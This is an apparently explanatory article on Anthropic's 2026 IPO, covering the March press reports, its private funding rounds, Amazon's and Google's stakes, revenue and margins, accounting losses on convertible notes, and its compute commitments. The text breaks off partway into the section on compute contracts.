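# Anthropic's 2026 IPO: the March reports, the computing costs behind it and the listing that followed

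## The March 2026 reports and the background to them

In late March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, was considering an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, as soon as October. Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT (Anthropic, 2026). Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reported that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion and made the sale the largest IPO on record.

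A listing opens a company to the widest possible range of investors, as Fiegerman (2026) explained when Anthropic began the formal process in June, and it lets early backers and employees sell their stakes more easily. Reuters' *Anthropic plans an IPO as early as 2026, FT reports* (2025) noted that a listed company can also pay for large acquisitions with its own shares.

### The company

A group that left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. According to the Miami Herald (2026), Anthropic designed its chatbots more for businesses and developers than for consumers, and for some years observers saw it as the upstart of the two. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that Delaware law requires to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of anyone its conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration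 Statement* (2026) defines that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

By the time of the March reports, Anthropic's sales were growing very fast, largely because of Claude Code, a tool that writes software. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Considers Fourth-Quarter IPO* (2026) cited a March 4 report that put Anthropic's run-rate revenue above $19 billion, up from $9 billion about three months earlier. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so $19 billion corresponds to roughly $1.6 billion in a recent month. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converted a later run rate of $65 billion a year to about $5.4 billion a month.

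These figures are annualized rates, which can be far higher than the revenue a company actually books over a year when it is growing this quickly. If the rate climbed evenly from $9 billion to $19 billion over those three months, Anthropic would have booked about $3.5 billion in the period.

### What Bloomberg and The Information each reported

Bloomberg Law's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) is time-stamped 1:05 a.m. UTC on March 27, which was still the evening of March 26 in the United States. The Information, a subscription news site covering the technology business, had published its own report, *Anthropic Discusses Going Public as Soon as the Fourth Quarter*, on March 26. Later articles often conflated the two reports.

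Bloomberg reported the month and the names of banks. It wrote that Anthropic had held early discussions with Wall Street banks about leading roles in a listing, and that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley were likely to be in the running for key roles both at Anthropic and at OpenAI, which was also preparing an IPO. The roles were for underwriters, banks that market a new share issue, help set its price and buy the shares for resale to investors. When Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of the sale in November, it listed 22 banks, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in the lead and JPMorgan in the tier below.

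Valida Pau and Sri Muppidi of The Information reported that bankers competing to take Anthropic public expected the company to raise more than $60 billion. That could have made its IPO the second biggest, after that of SpaceX, which then expected to raise as much as $75 billion. They added that neither company would settle its figure until just before its offering.

The $60 billion figure began as a forecast by people who wanted the business. Underwriters earn a discount on the shares they buy, so a bigger sale generally pays them more, and a bank pitching for a role has little reason to guess low. The forecast was still too low. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds in November at $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June.

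### Sixty billion dollars raised, or a company worth sixty billion?

Two outlets almost immediately mistook the amount Anthropic might raise in its IPO for the value of the whole company. On March 27, exchange4media's *Claude developer Anthropic weighs 2026 IPO plans* (2026) cited The Information for "valuations" of Anthropic that might exceed $60 billion. SQ Magazine (2026) said the company could target a valuation above $60 billion.

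Only weeks earlier, in February, investors had put $30 billion into Anthropic at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. A post-money valuation includes the new money, so they valued the company at $350 billion before investing and received a little under 8% of it. If Anthropic had been worth $60 billion at the end of March, it would have lost 84% of its value since February, in a period when its run-rate revenue more than doubled.

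The Information had described a $60 billion share sale. If all the shares had been new and priced at February's $380 billion valuation, the company would have been worth $440 billion after the sale, and the new shareholders would have owned about 14% of it. By November the share price was so much higher that the initial $81 billion sale covered only about 5% of the company.

SQ Magazine also reproduced a social media post in which the betting site Polymarket correctly used the verb "raise" but wrote that Anthropic was "seeking" at least $60 billion, presenting the bankers' expectation as the company's goal. The magazine itself wrote that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley were already in early talks, whereas Bloomberg had reported early talks with banks in general and named those three only as likely candidates. Anyone who read the story second-hand could easily have thought that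 the plan was firmer, and the company much smaller, than either newsroom had described.

### What the wording vouches for

Neither Bloomberg nor The Information named a source. Bloomberg cited "people familiar with the matter" who asked not to be named because the information was not public. That phrase can cover executives, bankers, lawyers and investors, and a reader cannot tell which of them spoke. Some such people have their own motives for talking. A banker may want to seem close to a large deal, and a shareholder may welcome reports that raise the price of a stake.

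Bloomberg's report that Anthropic was "considering" an IPO meant only that people in a position to know had told its reporters the company was weighing one. "As soon as October" sets an earliest date but no latest date, so a listing in November, a listing in 2028 or no listing at all would have been compatible with the story. The sentence about the three banks is weaker still, because it amounts to a prediction about a shortlist, and Bloomberg attributed it to only some of its sources. The Information likewise reported, according to PYMNTS's summary, that Anthropic's plans could change at any time and that the company could decide against going public. Anthropic did not immediately reply when PYMNTS asked for comment.

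A story built this way is very hard to prove wrong, so it deserves only modest credit for turning out right. The Information gave the fourth quarter, which was correct. Bloomberg gave October, which was a few weeks off, though strictly its report was not a forecast. The two newsrooms published nearly the same thing within a day, but that doesn't settle much, because they may have spoken to the same handful of people rather than to independent sources.

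Anthropic was hardly more definite when it did comment. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share sales. The company wrote that this gave it "the option to go public" after the SEC finished its review, depending on market conditions and other factors. It issued the notice under Rule 135, which allows a company to disclose a planned offering without the disclosure counting as an offer to sell. Part of the caution in such statements is therefore due to the law and does not show that a company has doubts about going public.

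### Earlier signs

Before the March reports, on December 2, 2025, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare for a listing that could come as early as 2026. Like Bloomberg, the paper relied on unnamed sources, but it gave more detail about who knew what. OODA Loop's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races OpenAI to go public* reproduces the opening of the article, in which two people with knowledge of the decision told the paper about the choice of law firm. "Multiple people" told it about discussions with large investment banks, which they described as preliminary and informal.

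Nusca (2025), in *Anthropic plows toward an IPO*, pointed out that Wilson Sonsini had worked on the IPOs of Google, LinkedIn and Lyft, so Anthropic's choice of the firm looked like a sign that it was preparing to list. But the firm had advised Anthropic since 2022, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares for a potential IPO race with OpenAI*. This makes the choice somewhat weaker evidence, because giving existing lawyers a new task is a smaller step than hiring a new firm. The bank talks were arguably better evidence, since a company has less need of investment banks in its ordinary business, but the people who described the talks also stressed that they were at an early stage.

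Anthropic played the story down. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that companies of its size commonly operate as if they were already publicly traded, and said, "We haven't made any decisions about when or even whether to go public." Axios' *Anthropic has no immediate plans to go public, comms chief says* (2025) reported on an interview that Sasha de Marigny, the company's chief communications officer, gave at an event in New York two days later.

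Both statements are consistent with the report that prompted them. A company can prepare for an IPO for months without deciding to hold one, and "immediate" is vague enough to allow for the just under six months that passed before Anthropic submitted its draft paperwork. Outsiders can learn very little from such denials. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said much the same about her company in November 2025, and OpenAI was still unlisted when Anthropic's shares began trading a year later.

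The March reports described plans that were further along than those in the December story. The earliest date for a listing had narrowed from some point in 2026 to the last quarter of that year, and talks with banks had turned to which of them would take the leading roles. In December Anthropic was negotiating with private investors over a valuation of more than $300 billion, and by March that round had closed at $380 billion.

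On March 26, the day of The Information's report, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the US government from designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and from banning federal agencies' use of its products. Anthropic had argued earlier that month that the ban could cost it billions of dollars. PYMNTS reported the ruling and the IPO discussions in the same article but did not link them.

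### From unnamed sources to a filing

Outsiders could check little of this until Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the SEC before an IPO and that includes the prospectus. Before that, as Morningstar noted, they had no audited earnings, no profit margins, no cash flow figures and no data on how much the company depended on its largest customers. In an S-1, unlike in a news report, the company makes the statements in its own name, and investors can sue over false ones.

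Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on October 26, 2026, seven months after the March reports. The cover page lists lawyers from Wilson Sonsini, which confirms that part of the Financial Times story. The share price and number of shares are still blank, much as The Information had suggested.

Anthropic needs compute, the specialized chips and data-center capacity that AI companies use to train and run their models. Ortutay reported that, according to the company's filings, it had already signed leases and other contracts that commit it to paying $900 billion for computing power and infrastructure over the coming years. It must pay $70 billion of that within the next 12 months, which is more than the minimum that bankers in March expected the entire IPO to raise.

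## Money raised from private investors before the listing

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as showing that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and still had about $131 billion on hand. PitchBook (2026), a data firm that tracks private investments, had put the total raised at $126.8 billion before the filing. Two funding rounds less than four months apart in 2026 brought in $95 billion.

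### How a private round works

In a private round, a company creates new shares and sells them to a fairly small group of investors at a negotiated price. The money goes to the company. Existing shareholders keep their shares, but each share is now a smaller part of the company, which is called dilution.

In February 2026, investors paid $30 billion for new Anthropic shares at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, which valued the company at $350 billion before their investment. If Anthropic had 3.5 billion shares beforehand, a figure chosen here for simplicity, each was worth $100, and the $30 billion bought 300 million new ones. The new investors then owned 300 million of 3.8 billion shares, or 7.9%. An existing holder's 10% stake shrank to 9.2% but was still worth $35 billion, because the company's value had risen by the amount invested. Dilution hurts existing holders only if the company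 sells the new shares too cheaply or wastes the money.

In February, a group of investors agreed on a price for new shares amounting to about a thirteenth of Anthropic. Applying that price to all the company's shares gave a post-money valuation of $380 billion, although nobody offered that amount for the whole company.

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) collects the figures Anthropic announced for each recent round. Dividing the amount raised by the valuation gives the share of the company that the new investors received.

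| Round | Date | Amount raised | Post-money valuation | Share of company sold | Run-rate revenue announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% | Not stated |
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | Over $5 billion |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | $14 billion |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | Over $47 billion |

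Anthropic gave up a similar slice of itself each time, but in under 15 months the price of that slice rose almost nineteenfold.

### The two rounds of 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced the Series G on February 12. GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, and the investment firm Coatue led the round. Lead investors usually negotiate the terms and put in some of the largest sums. Anthropic said it would spend the money on frontier research, product development and infrastructure. It reported run-rate revenue of $14 billion, including more than $2.5 billion from Claude Code. It also said that over 500 customers were spending at a rate of more than $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier.

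The investors included arms of Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley. Six weeks later, Bloomberg named the same three banks as likely candidates for leading roles in the IPO. Each bank was therefore competing to sell shares in a company that it or funds it managed already partly owned.

On May 28, Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion Series H round led by Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. Its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion earlier that month. Anthropic said it would use the money for safety and interpretability research (studying what happens inside AI models), for more compute, and to expand its products and partnerships. The round made it the world's most valuable AI startup, ahead of OpenAI (Quartz, 2026).

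Both totals include money that investors had already committed. The Series G included part of the combined investment of up to $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia had announced in November 2025. The Series H included $15 billion that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, had committed earlier, and $50 billion in new commitments. Adding these companies' announced commitments to the size of the rounds would therefore count some of the money twice.

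### Why the valuation rose so fast

By May, Anthropic's post-money valuation was about 2.5 times its February level. Part of the increase was the $65 billion in new cash. Excluding that money, investors valued the company at $900 billion, about 2.4 times the February figure.

Run-rate revenue grew faster than the valuation, to almost 3.4 times its February level. Investors in the Series H in May therefore paid roughly $21 for each dollar of run-rate revenue, compared with $27 in February. Run-rate revenue is a risky basis for such a comparison, but the jump in valuation can be explained without investors having become much more optimistic.

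Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure also fell relative to its revenue, from about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, according to S-1 figures in Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Anthropic had committed to much of this capacity in advance, so costs rose more slowly than sales. Around the time of the Series H, the company also expected its first quarterly operating profit, of $559 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Investors in May therefore had some evidence, which those in February had lacked, that the fast-growing business could cover its costs.

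The approaching IPO probably helped too, because investors tend to pay more for shares they expect to be able to sell soon. Anthropic submitted its draft paperwork to the SEC four days after it announced the Series H. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives a price of $589.01 a share for the main class of Series H stock, which investors bought in May. That became $58.90 when Anthropic split each share into ten in September, and the IPO price of $83 was 41% higher.

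### Amazon's and Google's conditional money

Amazon and Google paid part of their 2026 investments at once and made the rest depend on milestones. In April, Google committed up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due immediately and $30 billion to follow if milestones were met (Fortune, 2026). The contracts that Anthropic filed as exhibits to its S-1 allow Google to tie the $30 billion to targets for Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

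A March agreement also gave Google an option to buy up to $10 billion of stock at the IPO price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) says a purchase would reduce the funding still available from Google under a linked agreement. Google exercised the full option in November. If the purchase counts in full toward the $40 billion April commitment, at most $20 billion of that commitment was still to come.

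Amazon invested $5 billion in April and agreed to make up to $20 billion more available. Amazon wrote in its quarterly report, quoted by AllMind, that the additional sums become available only "as we reach certain delivery milestones of compute capacity". Amazon then put $5 billion of that into the Series H, which left $15 billion. The arrangement expires 30 months after an IPO, which would be in May 2029.

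Amazon's remaining funds become available as it delivers capacity that Anthropic has to pay for, so they should arrive at about the same time as the bills. Google's remaining money depends on Anthropic meeting sales targets, so Anthropic might receive none of it in a slump, when it would need cash most.

Outsiders can't judge how demanding the milestones are. According to Rijo, Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets, the units of capacity in Amazon's milestones, several of the prices at which notes convert into shares, and the prices of chips. It relied on an SEC rule that lets a company withhold contract terms if it treats them as confidential and they are not material, meaning not important to an investor's decision. It is debatable whether the conditions were immaterial, since they applied to as much as $45 billion before Google used its option.

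### Amazon's older notes and the 12% cap

Most of Amazon's claim on Anthropic comes from earlier, much smaller investments. Between 2023 and 2025 it invested $8 billion through convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares at a price fixed in advance. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share for notes from 2023 and 2024.

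By the time of the IPO, Amazon held notes with a face value of $6.2 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, calculate from the final prospectus that these could convert into 1.84 billion shares, at an average of about $3.37 each. The entire $65 billion Series H would have bought only about 1.1 billion shares at $58.90. Amazon's early loans were therefore a larger source of dilution for pre-IPO shareholders than the company's largest private round.

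Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon's notes convert into shares only while its stake is at or below 12% of Anthropic, and that Amazon chose not to waive this limit for the IPO. At the offering, notes converted into about 293 million shares. The rest can convert at the end of any quarter in which there is room under the limit, and Anthropic must repay in cash whatever remains when the notes fall due.

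Amazon nevertheless held 14.6% of the company after the IPO, including shares from its Series G and Series H investments. This is consistent with the 12% in the contract only if the contract measures Amazon's stake against a larger number of shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6% of the 13.2 billion outstanding after the sale, but would be 12% of about 16.1 billion. A count that included some employee stock options and other promised shares could plausibly reach that figure, since Cape Fear Advisors put the total issued or promised at 18.1 billion. If all of Amazon's notes had converted, it would have held 23.6%.

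Google's stake is capped at 14.99%, and it finished at 13.4%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains that if Google's $10 billion purchase had taken it past an agreed limit, it would have bought fewer shares and provided the rest of the money as a note.

Lichtenberg valued Amazon's holding at about $161 billion and Google's at about $147 billion, based on a price of $83 a share. Amazon had paid about $18 billion in all, and Google about $33 billion, including its purchase at the IPO.

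### What private investors could not supply

Few investors can put hundreds of millions of dollars into shares they may be unable to sell for years, and the overlap between Anthropic's two investor lists suggests how few. All four firms that led the Series H had also bought in the Series G, and 21 of the 27 financial firms that Anthropic named in May had been on its February list.

Suppliers made up part of the difference. The hyperscalers and three memory-chip makers, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, invested in the Series H. PitchBook pointed out that Amazon and Google were Anthropic's largest shareholders and also its largest business partners by revenue, so Anthropic could lose both sales and funding if either pulled back.

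The largest private round was also the last, so the lists don't show that private investors had reached their limit. But a listing brings in many buyers who could take little or no part before, including most individuals and the funds that track stock indexes. Mutual funds such as those run by Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, both investors in the Series H, can also buy more freely, because US rules limit hard-to-sell investments to 15% of their assets. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the IPO, including money from the extra shares that the underwriters had a right to buy. This was nearly as much as the Series G and Series H raised together.

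Private rounds also provided little cash to existing shareholders who wanted to sell, because the money went to the company. According to Anthropic's S-1, there was no public market for its ordinary voting shares before the offering, so shareholders who wanted to sell had to find a buyer and negotiate a price. Employees of private companies often depend on a tender offer, in which the company or its investors buy shares from staff at a set price. The company controls when that happens and how much each person can sell.

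Early backers stood to gain a great deal from being able to sell their shares more easily. The Next Web noted that the stake held by Accel, a venture capital firm, had more than quadrupled in value within months. Amazon and Google also benefit. They hold nonvoting shares, which generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

Investors sold very little of this stock in the IPO. Anthropic's announcement said that existing holders, whom it did not name, sold 23.6 million shares for just under $2 billion. Those shares made up about 2% of the offering.

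## What Anthropic earns, spends and loses

Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, and another $17.0 billion in the third quarter. It reported a net loss of $104 billion over those nine months, nearly all of it from revaluing notes and other financing that can be converted into shares. The business itself came close to breaking even after research and staff costs.

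The accounts in the October S-1 stopped at June 30. Anthropic added third-quarter figures in an amendment on November 2, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The 2026 figures in that amendment are unaudited.

### Revenue

IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so the slowdown wasn't only a result of the company's larger size.

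Price cuts explain a little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Adding that back would raise third-quarter growth only to 52%.

Mowshowitz blamed the slowdown on a temporary decline in the quality of Claude models relative to OpenAI's, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raised the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. The evidence so far doesn't clearly favor either view. The investment research firm Sacra estimates in *Anthropic* that run-rate revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. This 23% increase over three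 to four months is too fast for a saturated market but slower than growth in the third quarter.

Anthropic told investors to expect slower growth. It added in the S-1 that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all", though such warnings are routine in a prospectus.

### How customers pay

Business customers who pay by usage accounted for about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's first-half revenue, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic bills by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. It charges more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which the model reads.

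Sacra gives the price of Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If a programmer asks the model to fix a bug, and it reads 2 million tokens of code and writes 100,000, the reading costs $8 and the writing $2, for a total of $10. The same job would cost $5 on the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and $25 on the more powerful Fable 5.1, before any discount for text the model has already processed.

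A customer's bill depends on how much it uses Claude, not on how many employees it has. Software agents call the model repeatedly to carry out long tasks, so they can multiply a company's spending even if it adds no users. The bill can fall just as easily if the customer moves some of its tasks to a cheaper model or a competitor, and it may not need to cancel anything. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reported.

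Subscriptions supplied the other fifth of revenue. Individuals pay from $20 to $200 a month, and companies can buy seats for their staff. This income varies less with use, although monthly subscribers can cancel the next month. Subscriptions brought in roughly $3.7 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half.

### How much of the revenue is under contract

Before the S-1 came out, the analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that outsiders would need to know Anthropic's user retention and contract lengths to judge where it makes its money.

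Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same customers paid a year earlier, was about 900% at the end of September. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had the year before, though they were mostly free to spend less.

Anthropic's remaining performance obligations, the revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned, rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. They grew more slowly than revenue. The June figure equaled about 12 weeks of sales at the second quarter's pace, and the September figure equaled less than 11 weeks at the third quarter's.

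Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering large customers lower token prices if they sign non-cancellable multi-year deals with a minimum spend. It earns less per token in return for more certain revenue. Customers may use far more than their minimum, so the small backlog doesn't mean they are about to leave.

Anthropic has become less dependent on a few large customers. Two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to a Reuters report relayed by Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, and the five largest together supplied about 25%. In the third quarter alone, the five largest supplied 21%.

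By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from 950 a year earlier. They provided 74% of revenue, and around 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, an average of roughly $230 each. Losing any one customer would hurt less than it would have in 2025, but many could leave at once if a rival released a better coding model.

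Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It would lose some of those sales if it enforced its rules more strictly.

### Compute for customers and compute for research

Operating expenses in the first half came to about $17.0 billion. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, lists the main items:

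- $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure
- $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships
- $3.15 billion for personnel

That leaves about $1.7 billion for everything else.

Anthropic uses more of its compute to develop new models than to answer customers' requests. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put the share that serves customers at less than a third of an $8.9 billion compute bill. Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for cost of revenue, the direct cost of supplying what customers bought, is consistent with this. If all of that was compute, it was 27% of the bill, and about $6.5 billion went to research and other uses.

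Kahn also wrote that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. That cannot be right as worded, because it is more than the company spent on compute for all purposes. The figure is most likely the whole research and development expense, including researchers' pay. The $3.15 billion of personnel costs and the $6.5 billion of remaining compute add up to $9.65 billion, though the match may be partly coincidence, since some of those employees presumably work in sales or administration. Either way, $6.5 billion is the better estimate of research compute.

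The split determines the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Direct costs were $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, so the gross margin was 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Direct costs had risen 135% in a year, which means they were about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that half was $1.16 billion, so the gross margin was about 12%.

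More efficient models and fuller use of the chips could explain much of this improvement. But the same chips can often do either job, so a company has to estimate how much of their cost belongs to each, and a different method would produce a different margin. Leaving out research is also debatable, because customers can switch to a better model at any time and Anthropic has to keep developing new ones to keep its existing sales. After subtracting all computing costs, the first-half margin was 45%.

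### Revenue for each dollar of compute

Anthropic reports a measure it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by all spending on compute and infrastructure. This avoids the problem of dividing up the chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a ratio of 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic spent far more on compute than it earned. The table's first-quarter figures for compute and the operating result are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

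| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | Loss of $1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | Profit of $0.97 billion |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 | Loss of $0.57 billion |

Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs rose by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue.

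Anthropic attributes the decline mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity secured for several years. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, explains that the company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. It would therefore have ordered capacity for the third quarter of 2026 between early 2025, when it was selling less than $0.4 billion a quarter, and the third quarter of that year, when it sold $1.4 billion. Sales then reached $17 billion, which helps explain why Anthropic ran short and had to pay more for what was available.

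The $5.0 billion covers all short-term capacity, so only part of it is the extra cost of buying late. If short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, the same capacity under long contracts would have cost $3.3 billion, and the ratio would have stayed at about 2.1. A surcharge of that size is plausible, so Anthropic's explanation could account for the whole decline in the ratio, provided it rented little short-term capacity in the second quarter. The $600 million of price reductions mattered much less. Without them, the ratio would have been 1.78 instead of 1.72.

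If the explanation is right, the ratio should recover as cheaper long-term capacity arrives. Price cuts would be harder to reverse because they come from competition.

Anthropic has costs besides compute, so it needs a ratio well above 1 to make a profit. Given those costs in the third quarter, it would have broken even at about 1.82.

### The $974 million operating profit

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 (April to June), according to press reports. Williams notes that it was the company's first, and in May the company had expected only $559 million. Because Anthropic had lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, it still had an operating loss of $693 million for the first half. It lost another $567 million in the third quarter, according to Rijo, Nolan and Sacra, though Deutscher gives $536 million.

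Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss to short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, more than in the second quarter. Some headlines blamed the loss on short-term compute alone.

Compute did make the underlying business less profitable relative to its revenue. Anthropic's adjusted operating income, which excludes non-cash charitable contributions and stock-based compensation (pay in shares), rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion between the two quarters, but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue. This measure makes the company look somewhat more profitable than it is, because employees would presumably want more cash if they didn't get shares, and the shares they get dilute other shareholders' stakes.

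### Why the net losses were so much larger

Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the same half-year. The difference came from items that are not part of the operating result, such as gains and losses on financing.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | $8.1 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Revaluation of notes and other financing | About $34 billion | $72.4 billion | $21.9 billion |
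| Other items, net | About zero | $7.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Net loss | $42.0 billion | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

Most of the revaluation concerns convertible notes, such as those through which Amazon made its early investments. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and may later take 20 shares instead of repayment, at $5 a share. If the shares rise to $50, the note is worth $1,000. A company that carries such notes at their current value must then show a debt of $1,000 and book a $900 loss because its shares rose, even though it has paid out no money.

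At the price investors paid in May, Amazon's $6.2 billion of notes could have converted into shares worth about $108 billion. The rise in the notes' value could account for most of the roughly $128 billion of revaluation losses that Anthropic recorded from the start of 2025 to September 2026.

The revaluation losses used no cash. According to Franzen, the first half also included $8.7 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments. That is about $1 billion more than the "other items" in the table, so Anthropic must have had some offsetting income, probably interest on its large cash balance. If so, the main cash item below the operating line was an inflow.

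Notes that convert at such a low price dilute the other shareholders, so the accounting losses still reflect a real cost. But an investor who includes the new shares when calculating the value per share has already allowed for that dilution, and subtracting the losses as well would count it twice.

Mowshowitz dismissed the first-half loss, arguing that the notes are in effect already converted. In economic terms he is mostly right, because no holder would prefer repayment in cash to shares worth many times as much. But the notes may still affect Anthropic's reported results. The 12% limit on Amazon's stake left notes for about 1.5 billion shares unconverted at the IPO. If Anthropic continues to revalue them, each $1 rise in its share price will add about $1.5 billion to its reported loss, and each $1 fall will produce a paper gain of the same size.

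OpenAI's accounts have a similar gap. Cape Fear Advisors reported that the company had an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a total loss of $60.4 billion, and traced the difference to the same kind of revaluation.

### Cash flow

Anthropic's operating cash flow was $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026 and $6.6 billion over the first nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion in the same period of 2025. The company spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half, according to Tully, because it rented most of its computing capacity. That left about $3.45 billion of free cash flow for the half.

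A company can have an operating loss and positive cash flow at the same time. Adding stock-based pay and non-cash donations back to Anthropic's first-half operating loss gives adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion. The other $2.3 billion of cash flow came from other sources. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement in its cash flow to the timing of customers' payments and its own payments to suppliers. A company that collects from customers in June and pays suppliers in July has more cash on June 30 than it will a few weeks later. While sales are growing, this benefit tends to recur each quarter and get larger. It usually shrinks or reverses when growth stops, so the 2026 cash flow probably makes the business look somewhat stronger than it is.

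Anthropic's cash and short-term investments grew from $20.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $131.9 billion at the end of September 2026, before the IPO. Operating cash flow accounted for about 6% of that increase, and most of the rest came from investors.

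## The computing contracts and what they oblige Anthropic to pay

Anthropic has signed contracts that commit it to spending $900.9 billion, almost seven times its cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. The commitments are mostly for compute and run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owes part of the money however little capacity it uses. It may never have to pay other parts, because it can cancel some contracts and some suppliers may fail to build what they promised.

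### How a compute commitment works

A compute commitment is a contractual promise to pay for computing capacity, which the customer often reserves before the data center exists. The supplier builds the capacity in stages, and the customer starts paying for each stage when it becomes available. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that a cloud company can count on a minimum commitment but receives the money only as it delivers the capacity.

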